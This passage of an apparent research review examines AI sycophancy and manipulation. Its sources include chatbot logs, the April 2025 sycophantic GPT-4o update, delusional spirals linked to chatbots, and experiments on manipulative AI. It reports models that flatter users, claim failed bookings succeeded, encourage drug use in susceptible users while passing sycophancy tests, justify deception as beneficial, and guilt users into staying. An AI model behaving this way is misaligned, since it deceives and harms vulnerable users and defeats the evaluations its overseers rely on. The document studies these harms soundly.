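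Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they had actually adopted a false belief. They did so much less often than average when Claude had distorted their judgements or actions, probably because those cases often included an expression of regret. Users seem to rate Claude lower for harm they notice, and people usually don't notice that they have come to believe something false.

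Approval did not fall when Claude misled people about the facts, which resembles unearned trust. But people can enjoy a conversation without trusting it, and each rating covered the whole conversation. The researchers also could not know how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Users who press a thumbs-up button may differ from the many who never rate anything.

### How often people question an answer

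While Sharma and colleagues looked for harm, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, counted how often users visibly questioned what a chatbot told them. They used two public collections of conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to publish, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains conversations from people who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. WildChat users gave no ratings, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes, so their messages are the only evidence of what they thought.

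Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs. In 368,644 of these, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. An AI model sorted the responses into three groups. Users were "checking" if they asked for a source or confirmation, "challenging" if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if they carried on without doing either. They checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

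The answers gave users little to check. The chatbot appealed to some authority, such as research or experts, in 31.9% of answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The 31.9% is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of a small sample of the detected cases were real appeals to authority. After correcting for that, there were still about 16 answers that appealed to authority for every one with a web address. The 1.33% may be too low, because the collections do not preserve everything that users saw. For example, the search tool Perplexity shows its sources, but about 40% of its answers that seemed to cite something had no source left in the record.

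People did not necessarily trust the other 71.3% of answers. A user who moved on may have looked the answer up in another window, disbelieved it and dropped the subject, or not cared whether it was right. The study also omits the last answer in every conversation, because no message follows it. After that answer, the user may have left satisfied to act on the advice or given up in disappointment.

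Questioning the chatbot during the conversation doesn't always protect the user either. Asking "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the same chatbot, and a sycophantic chatbot may abandon a correct answer because the user seems to doubt it.

Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five checkable answers, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 70% or more of those answers. Technical help had a larger share of these conversations than writing did (14.0% compared with 5.2%). This may be because people can see at once that a program still does not run, but cannot test praise for an essay in the same way.

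Biswas and Lin recorded eleven features of the answers, including hedging, expressions of confidence and appeals to authority. Users checked and challenged answers that appealed to authority somewhat more often than other answers, so these appeals did not seem to make people less careful. But they did not record praise or agreement, so the study cannot show whether people question agreeable answers less. Someone could use the same collections of conversations to find out.

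That analysis would first have to account for automated use. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), WildChat has huge spikes in activity after September 2024, many of them consisting of near-identical messages that look automated. Biswas and Lin used data up to July 2025, so some of the "users" who never questioned an answer may have been programs.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) follows individuals for longer than either of those studies. It draws on ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people, some of which went back to December 2022. By mid-2025 most of these people had revealed personal data, and the kinds of data became more varied over time. The researchers interpret this as growing trust and reliance. However, sharing personal data with a chatbot mainly shows trust that the chatbot won't use the data to do harm, which is different from trusting its advice.

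### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Logs like these are hard to interpret because many things change at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that suddenly made ChatGPT more sycophantic for almost everyone who used it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

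OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had rated with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

The warning signs before the release were weak. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

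OpenAI's update was a missed natural experiment for research on trust. In a natural experiment, an event changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to them, so it works somewhat like random assignment. Users had not asked for a more sycophantic chatbot, and OpenAI had not announced the change because it expected the update to be subtle. Researchers with access to the logs could have compared how often the same people questioned answers, or accepted wrong ones, before, during and after the few days the update was live.

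The order of the rollback would also have helped in estimating the update's effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to get it later on 29 April, so for some hours mainly paying users had the new version. In an invented example, free users challenge 24% of answers before they get the old version back and 28% afterwards, while the rate among paying users rises from 25% to 26% over the same hours. News coverage might explain a one-point rise in both groups, which would leave three points as the estimated effect of removing the update.

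This comparison would have had its own problems, because the new instructions had already removed much of the sycophancy by then, many users had read about it, and a few days may be too short for trust to change. The test before the release offered a cleaner comparison because it preceded any publicity. OpenAI says such tests track ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These measures show whether people like a model but not whether it misleads them more often. The company's account gives no figures on how the update affected users' trust, checking of answers or decisions.

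Researchers outside OpenAI have had to rely on what people post in public. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the largest of these sources, a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That was almost a year before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have started the trend. The paper does not claim that GPT-4o caused it either, because OpenAI introduced other features around the same time, including memory and a more advanced voice mode.

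Posts are a poor guide to how common something is, because people write about what seems new or moving. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of complaints about the change involved emotional use of the chatbot. Dai and colleagues cite research that put such use at about 2% of ChatGPT messages, and they take the contrast as a sign of how much this use matters to the people involved. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users after the complaints, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

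*Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked the topics and mood of daily posts in a forum for people with AI partners, and tested whether they shifted when GPT-5 was released. The same method could show how people talked about the April update, but not whether they believed what the model told them.

### What users say about flattery

Some users notice sycophancy and discuss it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched the same Reddit forum for 73 words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025, after the April update, and read some of them closely. They estimated how common each theme was by counting words associated with it.

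By this method, 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative. About 8% concerned instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic, and 1.29% concerned a loss of trust. These are percentages of the discussion, not of users, and the search found only people already discussing the subject. A sarcastic "brilliant" can also be counted as praise. The similar shares of positive and negative discussion are therefore weak evidence that opinion is evenly split.

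The individual accounts are more informative. Some people valued the validation and said it had helped them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. One, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people in distress that it took courage to seek help. These people's trust was deserved if support was all they wanted from GPT-4o.

Others had relied on ChatGPT's judgement and stopped trusting it when they discovered how readily it agreed. An entrepreneur proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether it would object, and it supported them all. Another user had been sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT said so. After learning that the praise meant little, this person could no longer tell which ideas were good, lost all motivation and abandoned the project.

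People tested for sycophancy by asking about work whose quality they already knew, pretending to be someone else, asking the same question in different ways, or comparing ChatGPT's answers with another chatbot's. When a test lowered their trust, the change was justified because it was based on evidence of how the chatbot actually behaved. Others learned to skip the compliments, which saves time but does not correct an answer that leans towards the user's opinion.

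Noshin and colleagues could hear only from people who had noticed the problem, because people misled by flattery have no reason to post about it. Users' memories can also be unreliable. One person remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, although the version OpenAI had to withdraw for sycophancy was released in April.

### People who developed delusions

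The most serious reports concern people who came to believe that they had made a great scientific discovery, that someone was watching them, or that their chatbot was conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. In some cases, relatives shared the logs. Some of the 19 came through a support group, and others had appeared in news reports. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

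The researchers drew up 28 labels for users' and chatbots' messages and had an AI model apply them. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a test sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had at least one label that the researchers counted as sycophancy. That figure overstates undeserved agreement, because one of the most common labels was for summarising what the user had said, which a good listener also does. Better evidence is that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs.

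All 19 users treated the chatbot as a conscious being at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as conscious. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write them. The chatbot was also much more likely to express romantic interest soon after the user did.

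The study has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues included only people who reported harm, and they left out logs without signs of delusion, so researchers can't use the data to estimate how often long, flattering conversations harm heavy users. To find out whether sycophancy caused the harm, they would also need logs from people who talked to similar chatbots for just as long and stayed well. Interviewed for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), Moore said only that chatbots seem to encourage delusional spirals "or at least play a role in" them.

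Lawsuits have the same selection problem, and they also present only one side's claims. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI. According to Moore and colleagues, the allegations include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Plaintiffs choose which parts of a conversation to quote, and a court may not accept that the chatbot caused what happened.

The clinical literature is also at an early stage. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, review it and suggest that three features of chatbots may combine to strengthen a delusion. A chatbot adopts the user's words and style, produces new material based on the user's history and ideas, and validates what the user says without testing it against reality.

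In one case from news reports, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages on a receipt from a Chinese restaurant. ChatGPT sycophantically agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis. It then went beyond agreement and claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend and intelligence agencies, which added personal details to a vague suspicion.

Augustin and colleagues think that sycophancy may be the most important of the three, partly because it can produce false certainty in simulations such as those by Chandra and colleagues. But they present the combined effect as a hypothesis, and no study has tested it on patients.

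They also distinguish two roles a chatbot might play. As an "amplifier", it worsens an existing illness, perhaps in someone who already tends to jump to conclusions or see hidden intentions. As a "catalyst", it helps bring on delusions in someone with no such history, in a process that may have more in common with joining a cult than with schizophrenia. Most reported cases lack a proper psychiatric assessment, so it is often impossible to tell which role the chatbot played.

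Even a documented case may not show whether a chatbot caused the harm. In the first published clinical report of a new psychosis associated with AI, the patient recovered, stopped taking antipsychotic medication, went back to the chatbot and relapsed. Either the chatbot or the lack of medication could explain the relapse. Moore and colleagues cite a larger review of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, but the notes cannot establish the cause either.

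OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many people with these illnesses presumably use chatbots anyway, so the figure does not show how many became ill because of one. According to Augustin and colleagues, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Researchers cannot yet calculate the risk because nobody knows how many people use chatbots as intensively as those in the reported cases without becoming ill.

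## Whether agreeableness amounts to manipulation

ChatGPT reinforced a man's suspicions by claiming to find hidden messages on a restaurant receipt. As far as anyone knows, nobody wanted him to believe in the messages or gained from it. Whether he was manipulated is debatable, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

### What counts as manipulation

Imagine three writers who each show a chatbot the first chapter of a novel.

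- The first writer's chatbot replies that the dialogue is lively and the book is worth finishing. It would have replied differently to a dull chapter, which is as close as a chatbot comes to sincere encouragement.
- The second writer's chatbot calls the chapter brilliant, as it does with almost any chapter, because people gave such replies higher ratings during its training.
- The third writer's chatbot belongs to a company that prints books for a fee. The company has instructed it to call every chapter brilliant so that writers will pay £2,000 to see their novel in print.

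In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, such as a fear or a common bias. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. One objection is that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect these are mostly failed attempts at concealment. Once people notice a tactic, they can take it into account like any other influence.

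Another account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. This account explains guilt trips well, because they make people feel guiltier than they should. It is harder to apply to charm, since someone who buys a raffle ticket to please a charming neighbour may not be mistaken about anything.

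People also say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, that covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising, since a person who feels charmed or guilty still deliberates. If it means any non-rational influence, it covers dressing smartly for a job interview. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer a narrower definition for AI. They call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

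1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to make their decision-making worse or less their own.

Because reinforcing a belief is enough for the first condition, a chatbot can manipulate people by agreeing with what they already think.

The accounts give these verdicts on the three writers:

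| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | El-Sayed and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise that depends on the chapter's quality | No | No | No |
| Praise learned from ratings | Hidden, but perhaps not intended | Yes if the chapter is poor, on some versions | Probably, if the chapter is poor |
| Praise used to sell printing | Yes, unless the writer sees through it | Yes, if it misleads the writer | Yes |

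Most ordinary sycophancy resembles the second case, where the accounts disagree. The writer cannot see that the praise comes from the chatbot's training, but nobody set out to exploit her. If her chapter is poor, she now believes something false. Some philosophers would call that manipulation only if whoever influenced her thought the belief was false, which is hard to establish for a chatbot. In the third case, the praise might be true, but it could still count as trickery if it draws her attention to her talent and away from whether £2,000 is a sensible price.

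El-Sayed and colleagues list praise and sycophancy as ways of building trust and rapport, which can make people more receptive to good arguments as well as to manipulation. They do not treat either as manipulative in itself, and they rate the risk from this group of techniques as intermediate, below that of deception or threats.

Showing that agreeable AI fits a definition of manipulation also does not prove that it harms people. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation's deepest harm is to people's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that people can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy.

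### Does manipulation require intent?

The best reason to require intent is that nobody can give advice without some non-rational influence. A chatbot has to mention one option first and adopt some tone. If every unintended effect of those choices counted as manipulation, almost every reply would be manipulative, and calling a reply manipulative would no longer identify anything wrong with it. An example from a related debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why intent matters. Passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into one another, but that is quite different from a man using the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

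The best argument against requiring intent is that people can manipulate others without consciously planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend this. Young children also manipulate their parents before they can form complicated intentions. A program that tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most could likewise settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, and those tactics would mislead customers just as much as if someone had planned them.

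Some philosophers take a middle position. Michael Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer does not care whether the method gives people good reasons. Another view holds designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent manipulation. These views suit chatbots best because they distinguish between a company that checks its chatbot for undeserved praise and tries to remove it, and one that rewards high ratings and never checks. On either view, it matters that OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update.

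European lawmakers have also looked beyond intent. A draft of the EU's AI Act that El-Sayed and colleagues quote would have banned certain manipulative techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting people's behaviour. In the Act that passed, the ban applies only when these techniques cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which probably excludes praise that leads a writer to overestimate her first chapter.

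### A large experiment on deliberate manipulation

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the effects of deliberate manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Each study covered one country and one subject (public policy, investment or health supplements). The AI was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

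Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on which of two invented supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them to one of three groups:

- One group talked to an AI with a covert goal, such as promoting one of the supplements. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- Another group talked to an AI with a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
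- The control group read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to an AI.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to involve real money. They could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest extra money in their chosen funds, or spend some of their bonus on a trial of a supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the groups and products were fictitious.

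The table shows how many of the people who had disagreed with the promoted side switched to it, and how many of all participants committed money. The percentages come from the study's published counts.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
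| Investment: invested the extra money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both AIs changed more minds than the cards did on policy and investment, and more people invested money after talking to them. The differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance. On health, only the AI with manipulative instructions got more people to change sides than the cards did.

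An AI can answer questions and supply arguments that six cards cannot, so the gap between the cards and the AIs does not isolate the effect of manipulation. Comparing the two AIs is more informative. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate contained at least one of the eight manipulative tactics that the researchers counted, compared with 8.8% from the AI with only a covert goal. Yet the two AIs did not differ detectably on any of the policy outcomes.

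People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, so the AI may have appealed to fear and guilt when people were already resisting. The counts of tactics are also rough, because the AI model that did the counting was only 57% accurate on a set of difficult examples, though it was about 95% accurate on clear ones.

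The manipulative instructions did make a difference on health and investment. On health, 55% of people changed sides when the AI had been told to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it had not. On investment, among people who already favoured the promoted fund or had no preference, 49% moved much further towards it with the instructions and 42% without. But the instructions may have changed more than the AI's tactics. Participants in the health studies rated the AI told to manipulate 3.3 out of 5 for knowledge and the other AI 2.8, so it may have persuaded more people because it seemed better informed. The researchers did not count tactics in the health or investment conversations.

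Participants' impressions of the AI bear more directly on trust. In the policy studies, people who had talked to an AI with only a covert goal, to win them over to one side, rated it 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective and 3.6 for making their best interests its main priority. The AI told to manipulate scored only slightly lower, at 3.5 on both. Many people therefore trusted the AI's motives too much. They did so even when it had not been told to flatter them, although nobody measured how agreeable it was.

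The eight tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging other groups, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The study shows that several familiar tactics are unreliable, but it did not test flattery or agreement.

Results varied between countries as well as subjects. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a chatbot's failure to manipulate people in one country is weak evidence that it would fail in another.

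### Manipulation that nobody requested

Models may also manipulate people without being told to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that a model could learn to manipulate people by imitating the novels and other texts it was trained on. It could also learn this from human ratings, if confident language leads raters to approve incorrect answers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated the second route with simulated users. They started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another AI model played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the Llama model towards conversations that the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with new conversations.

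When a booking failed, users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme opinions. When users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded support for the idea, it learned to encourage them.

Few real people are likely to reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the drug and theft conversations with only 2% of users responding that way. The chatbot had some background on each user, and those 2% had traits such as being gullible or dependent on it. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the background did not describe the users as gullible.

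Agreement and manipulation were the same behaviour in this experiment, because the chatbot exploited susceptible people by supporting what they already wanted to do. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy. A company could therefore measure its chatbot's average sycophancy, find no change, and miss serious harm to a few people.

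Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Filtering out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filtered chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but tried to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

The researchers also asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often treated deceiving people as acceptable if it supposedly benefited them. Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers, so this apparent evidence of intent cannot settle the philosophical dispute.

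The experiment shows what training can produce, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. The susceptible users were simulated, and the reward came directly from their ratings, without the other signals that companies normally use. The model was also small and is now old, although larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

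About five months later, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites OpenAI's account as a sign of the risks of learning from user feedback. That version flattered almost everyone, which probably helped people notice it within days. A chatbot that flattered only the most susceptible users would be harder to catch.

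*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested companion apps already on sale, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A GPT model chatted with the apps as if it were a human user. After four replies from the app, it sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 1,200 responses to these goodbyes and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In one, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it. In others, it pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

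These tactics do not fit the hidden-influence account well, since a companion that says it will be hurt is applying pressure openly. They are also the opposite of agreement, because the companion resists when the user wants to leave. But they plausibly depend on earlier warmth. A plea to stay has little force from a stranger but may work on a user who has come to see the companion as a friend. That part of the research could not show this, because the user was a program with no feelings to exploit. It is also unclear from the responses whether the developers wanted the tactics or the models picked them up in training.

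### Persuasion through facts

Charm may matter less than information when AI is used to change people's political opinions. Akbulut and colleagues cite *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), which found in large experiments that an AI's persuasiveness came mainly from how rich in facts its replies were, rather than from the model's size or how well it tailored its message to the person. They also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

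This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding that validation made people's views more extreme only when the chatbot also supplied facts. It may also explain why extra manipulative tactics added so little in the policy studies, where both AIs could argue at length.

Persuading people with factual claims can still be manipulative if the claims are false or unfairly chosen. Few people can check twenty claims during a ten-minute conversation, so an AI trained to persuade could become more persuasive by adding claims, whether or not they are accurate. Accuracy may matter little to persuasion, since Jones and colleagues' AI was almost as persuasive when it argued for falsehoods as when it argued for the truth. A chatbot can also mislead with accurate statements if it leaves out those that favour the other side. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the ways an AI can influence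 a choice, separately from flattery and rapport.

A chatbot that never compliments users could still mislead them with one-sided evidence, so a plain, businesslike tone is not a sign of safety.

### Does trust won by agreement make manipulation easier?

The fear behind much of this research is that a chatbot will win people's trust by agreeing with them and then use that trust against them. For this to happen, agreement has to raise trust, and that trust has to make people easier to influence later. Some evidence supports each step, but the main experiments have not tested them together.

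Sun and Wang's experiment supports the first step, because agreement without compliments raised trust. But the extra trust did not noticeably increase the AI's influence on people's attitudes.

The best evidence for the second step comes from an experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students were easier to deceive once they had learned to trust an accurate adviser. But every adviser agreed with the students equally often, so the experiment does not show that agreement produces trust that a deceiver could exploit.

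Other evidence is consistent with the fear that agreeableness amounts to manipulation, but it is only correlational and has simpler explanations. Flattery was correlated with successful persuasion in the same experiments, and deference or attachment to Claude was correlated with signs of harm in Claude's logs.

Two experiments came closer to testing the whole sequence, and both are somewhat reassuring. In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier study, warmth made the assistant less persuasive, but the study tested compliments rather than agreement. In Velez and colleagues' trial, people used a chatbot for four weeks before it began covertly arguing against their opinions. Their opinions barely changed, but the researchers did not vary how agreeable the chatbot had been.

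Agreement may also be of limited use for manipulation. A chatbot that always agrees can push people further the way they already lean, as Williams and colleagues' model did with users who wanted to take drugs. To change their minds, it has to stop agreeing, and it may then lose some of the trust it gained. Selling something avoids this problem, because the company that prints novels can praise a writer's talent and recommend its own services without contradicting her. The risk from trust won by agreement is therefore probably greatest when a manipulator wants people to do more of what already tempts them, or to buy something they have no firm opinion about. Most of the persuasion experiments instead measured whether people would change their minds about a policy or a fact.

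## Research designs that could separate earned from unearned trust

A chatbot made more sycophantic usually also becomes warmer, praises people more and gives more wrong answers. If trust then rises, people may have enjoyed the praise, taken the agreement as a sign of good judgement, or missed the errors. An experiment that compares a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one can't separate these explanations.

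To separate the causes, researchers have to vary them independently. Most of the necessary methods already appear in published studies, though usually only one or two in any one study.

### Crossing accuracy with agreeableness

Jacovi and colleagues proposed changing how trustworthy a system really is and checking whether trust follows. Researchers could change the system's manner in the same experiment, so that people get an accurate or less accurate chatbot with a neutral or agreeable tone. In an invented example, people follow the advice at these rates:

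| | Accurate chatbot | Less accurate chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Agreeable tone | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
| Difference | 8 points | 22 points | |

The 20-point change estimates how strongly reliance responds to accuracy when the tone is neutral. When the tone is agreeable, the same change in accuracy shifts reliance by only 6 points.

The 8- and 22-point differences estimate the effect of tone alone, since accuracy is the same within each column. This extra reliance is unearned in both columns. It probably does little harm with the accurate chatbot, because most of the extra advice people follow is right, but it could do a lot of harm with the less accurate one.

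Subtracting 20 from 6 gives −14, so agreeableness weakens the link between accuracy and reliance by 14 percentage points. If people had followed the agreeable chatbots 78% and 58% of the time, this figure would have been zero. Agreeableness would then have made people more compliant without making them less sensitive to accuracy.

People may follow an accurate chatbot more because they recognise individual answers as right, or because they have learned that it is usually right. To find out which, researchers could end the experiment with questions on which every chatbot gives the same advice in the same tone, and half of that advice is wrong. Any difference in how often groups follow this advice would come from what people had learned or felt earlier.

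Researchers also need to analyse right and wrong advice separately, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did. Without that step, it is easy to misread the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, which comes close to this design. Warmth doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers, which Yazan and colleagues emphasise as overreliance. But it also raised the odds of agreeing with right answers by a factor of about 1.9, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the two effects are so similar, warmth seems to have made people more compliant in general, not worse at spotting errors. Everyone also saw three right and three wrong answers, so the quiz could not test whether people relied more on chatbots that were more accurate overall.

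The main threat is that changing a chatbot's tone also changes its content. Yazan and colleagues addressed this by having the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers, then giving every warm answer the same kind of opening and closing. The resulting contrast in warmth was modest, since people rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66. In live conversations, researchers would have to check afterwards that both versions were equally accurate.

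A university laboratory could run this experiment online. Giving participants wrong answers to quiz questions is fairly easy to justify ethically, provided that everyone learns the right answers at the end. It would be much harder to justify giving people wrong answers about their own health.

### Separating warmth, praise and agreement

An "agreeable tone" still combines several behaviours. Sun and Wang partly separated these by varying compliments and agreement independently, but they also told their complimentary chatbot to be warm. They told their agreeing chatbot to stress only the benefits of self-driving cars to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, which changed the facts people heard as well as the side the chatbot took. Participants also rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81 out of 7).

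An experiment could switch a chatbot's warmth, praise and agreement on and off independently, giving eight versions that all present the same facts. Researchers could then estimate how each component affects trust and reliance, and test whether praise makes agreement less believable, as Sun and Wang's results suggest.

Agreement has to be crossed with whether the user was right, because agreeing with a correct answer is just good advice. On a question with two possible answers, the chatbot is right if it agrees with a right answer or disagrees with a wrong one. Researchers can use this to build advisers that differ greatly in agreement but not in accuracy. Suppose someone first answers a long list of questions alone, and a computer picks ten that they got right and ten that they got wrong:

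| | Agrees when the person is right | Agrees when the person is wrong | Total agreement | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable adviser | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Disagreeable adviser | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

If people trust the agreeable adviser more, accuracy can't be the reason. Nor is its agreement a useful clue to accuracy here. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), a study of human advisers, gives a formula for how often two independent judges agree on such questions:

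agreement = (accuracy of A × accuracy of B) + (1 − accuracy of A) × (1 − accuracy of B)

Any independent adviser, good or bad, should agree 50% of the time with someone who is right half the time. Most people will think they did better than that, so researchers should record participants' confidence. Otherwise, researchers could mistake overconfidence for a preference for agreement.

The harmful cases in this design are the eight in which the adviser agrees with a mistake. The person's answer stays the same in these cases whether or not they rely on the advice, so researchers need to measure confidence or offer a choice with money at stake. If someone is 60% sure of a wrong answer and becomes 85% sure after the chatbot agrees, the agreement may have influenced them. A group that gets no advice would show how much confidence rises when people think again. Participants could also choose how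 much of a bonus to bet on their answer, or pay a few pence to look it up. People who trust the agreement too much would bet more on their mistakes and pay to check them less often.

Letting participants make real choices can undermine an experiment, because they then select their own treatment. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* largely avoided this problem by asking people whether they wanted AI help with a task but acting on the answer in only a small share of cases. People had a reason to answer truthfully, and random assignment still determined what happened to nearly everyone.

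Testing eight versions requires a large sample, so several university laboratories might have to share the work. They should start with factual questions, because a chatbot assigned to agree with a participant about a real quarrel could encourage them to hurt the other person, who never consented to the study.

### Varying feedback and its delay

Jones and colleagues found that people relied less on bad advisers when they learned the right answers straight away. In everyday life, people usually learn the answers later, and sometimes they never do. An experiment could give people feedback immediately, a week later, on one question in five, or not at all, and vary how agreeable the chatbot is within each of these conditions.

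The key measure is how much feedback reduces the effect of agreeableness. In a hypothetical result, people follow wrong advice from an agreeable chatbot more often than from a less agreeable one, by 20 percentage points without feedback, 4 with immediate feedback and 17 with feedback a week later. This would suggest that agreeableness matters most when people can't quickly discover mistakes. If the effect stayed near 20 points in all three conditions, learning about mistakes would not be enough to protect people.

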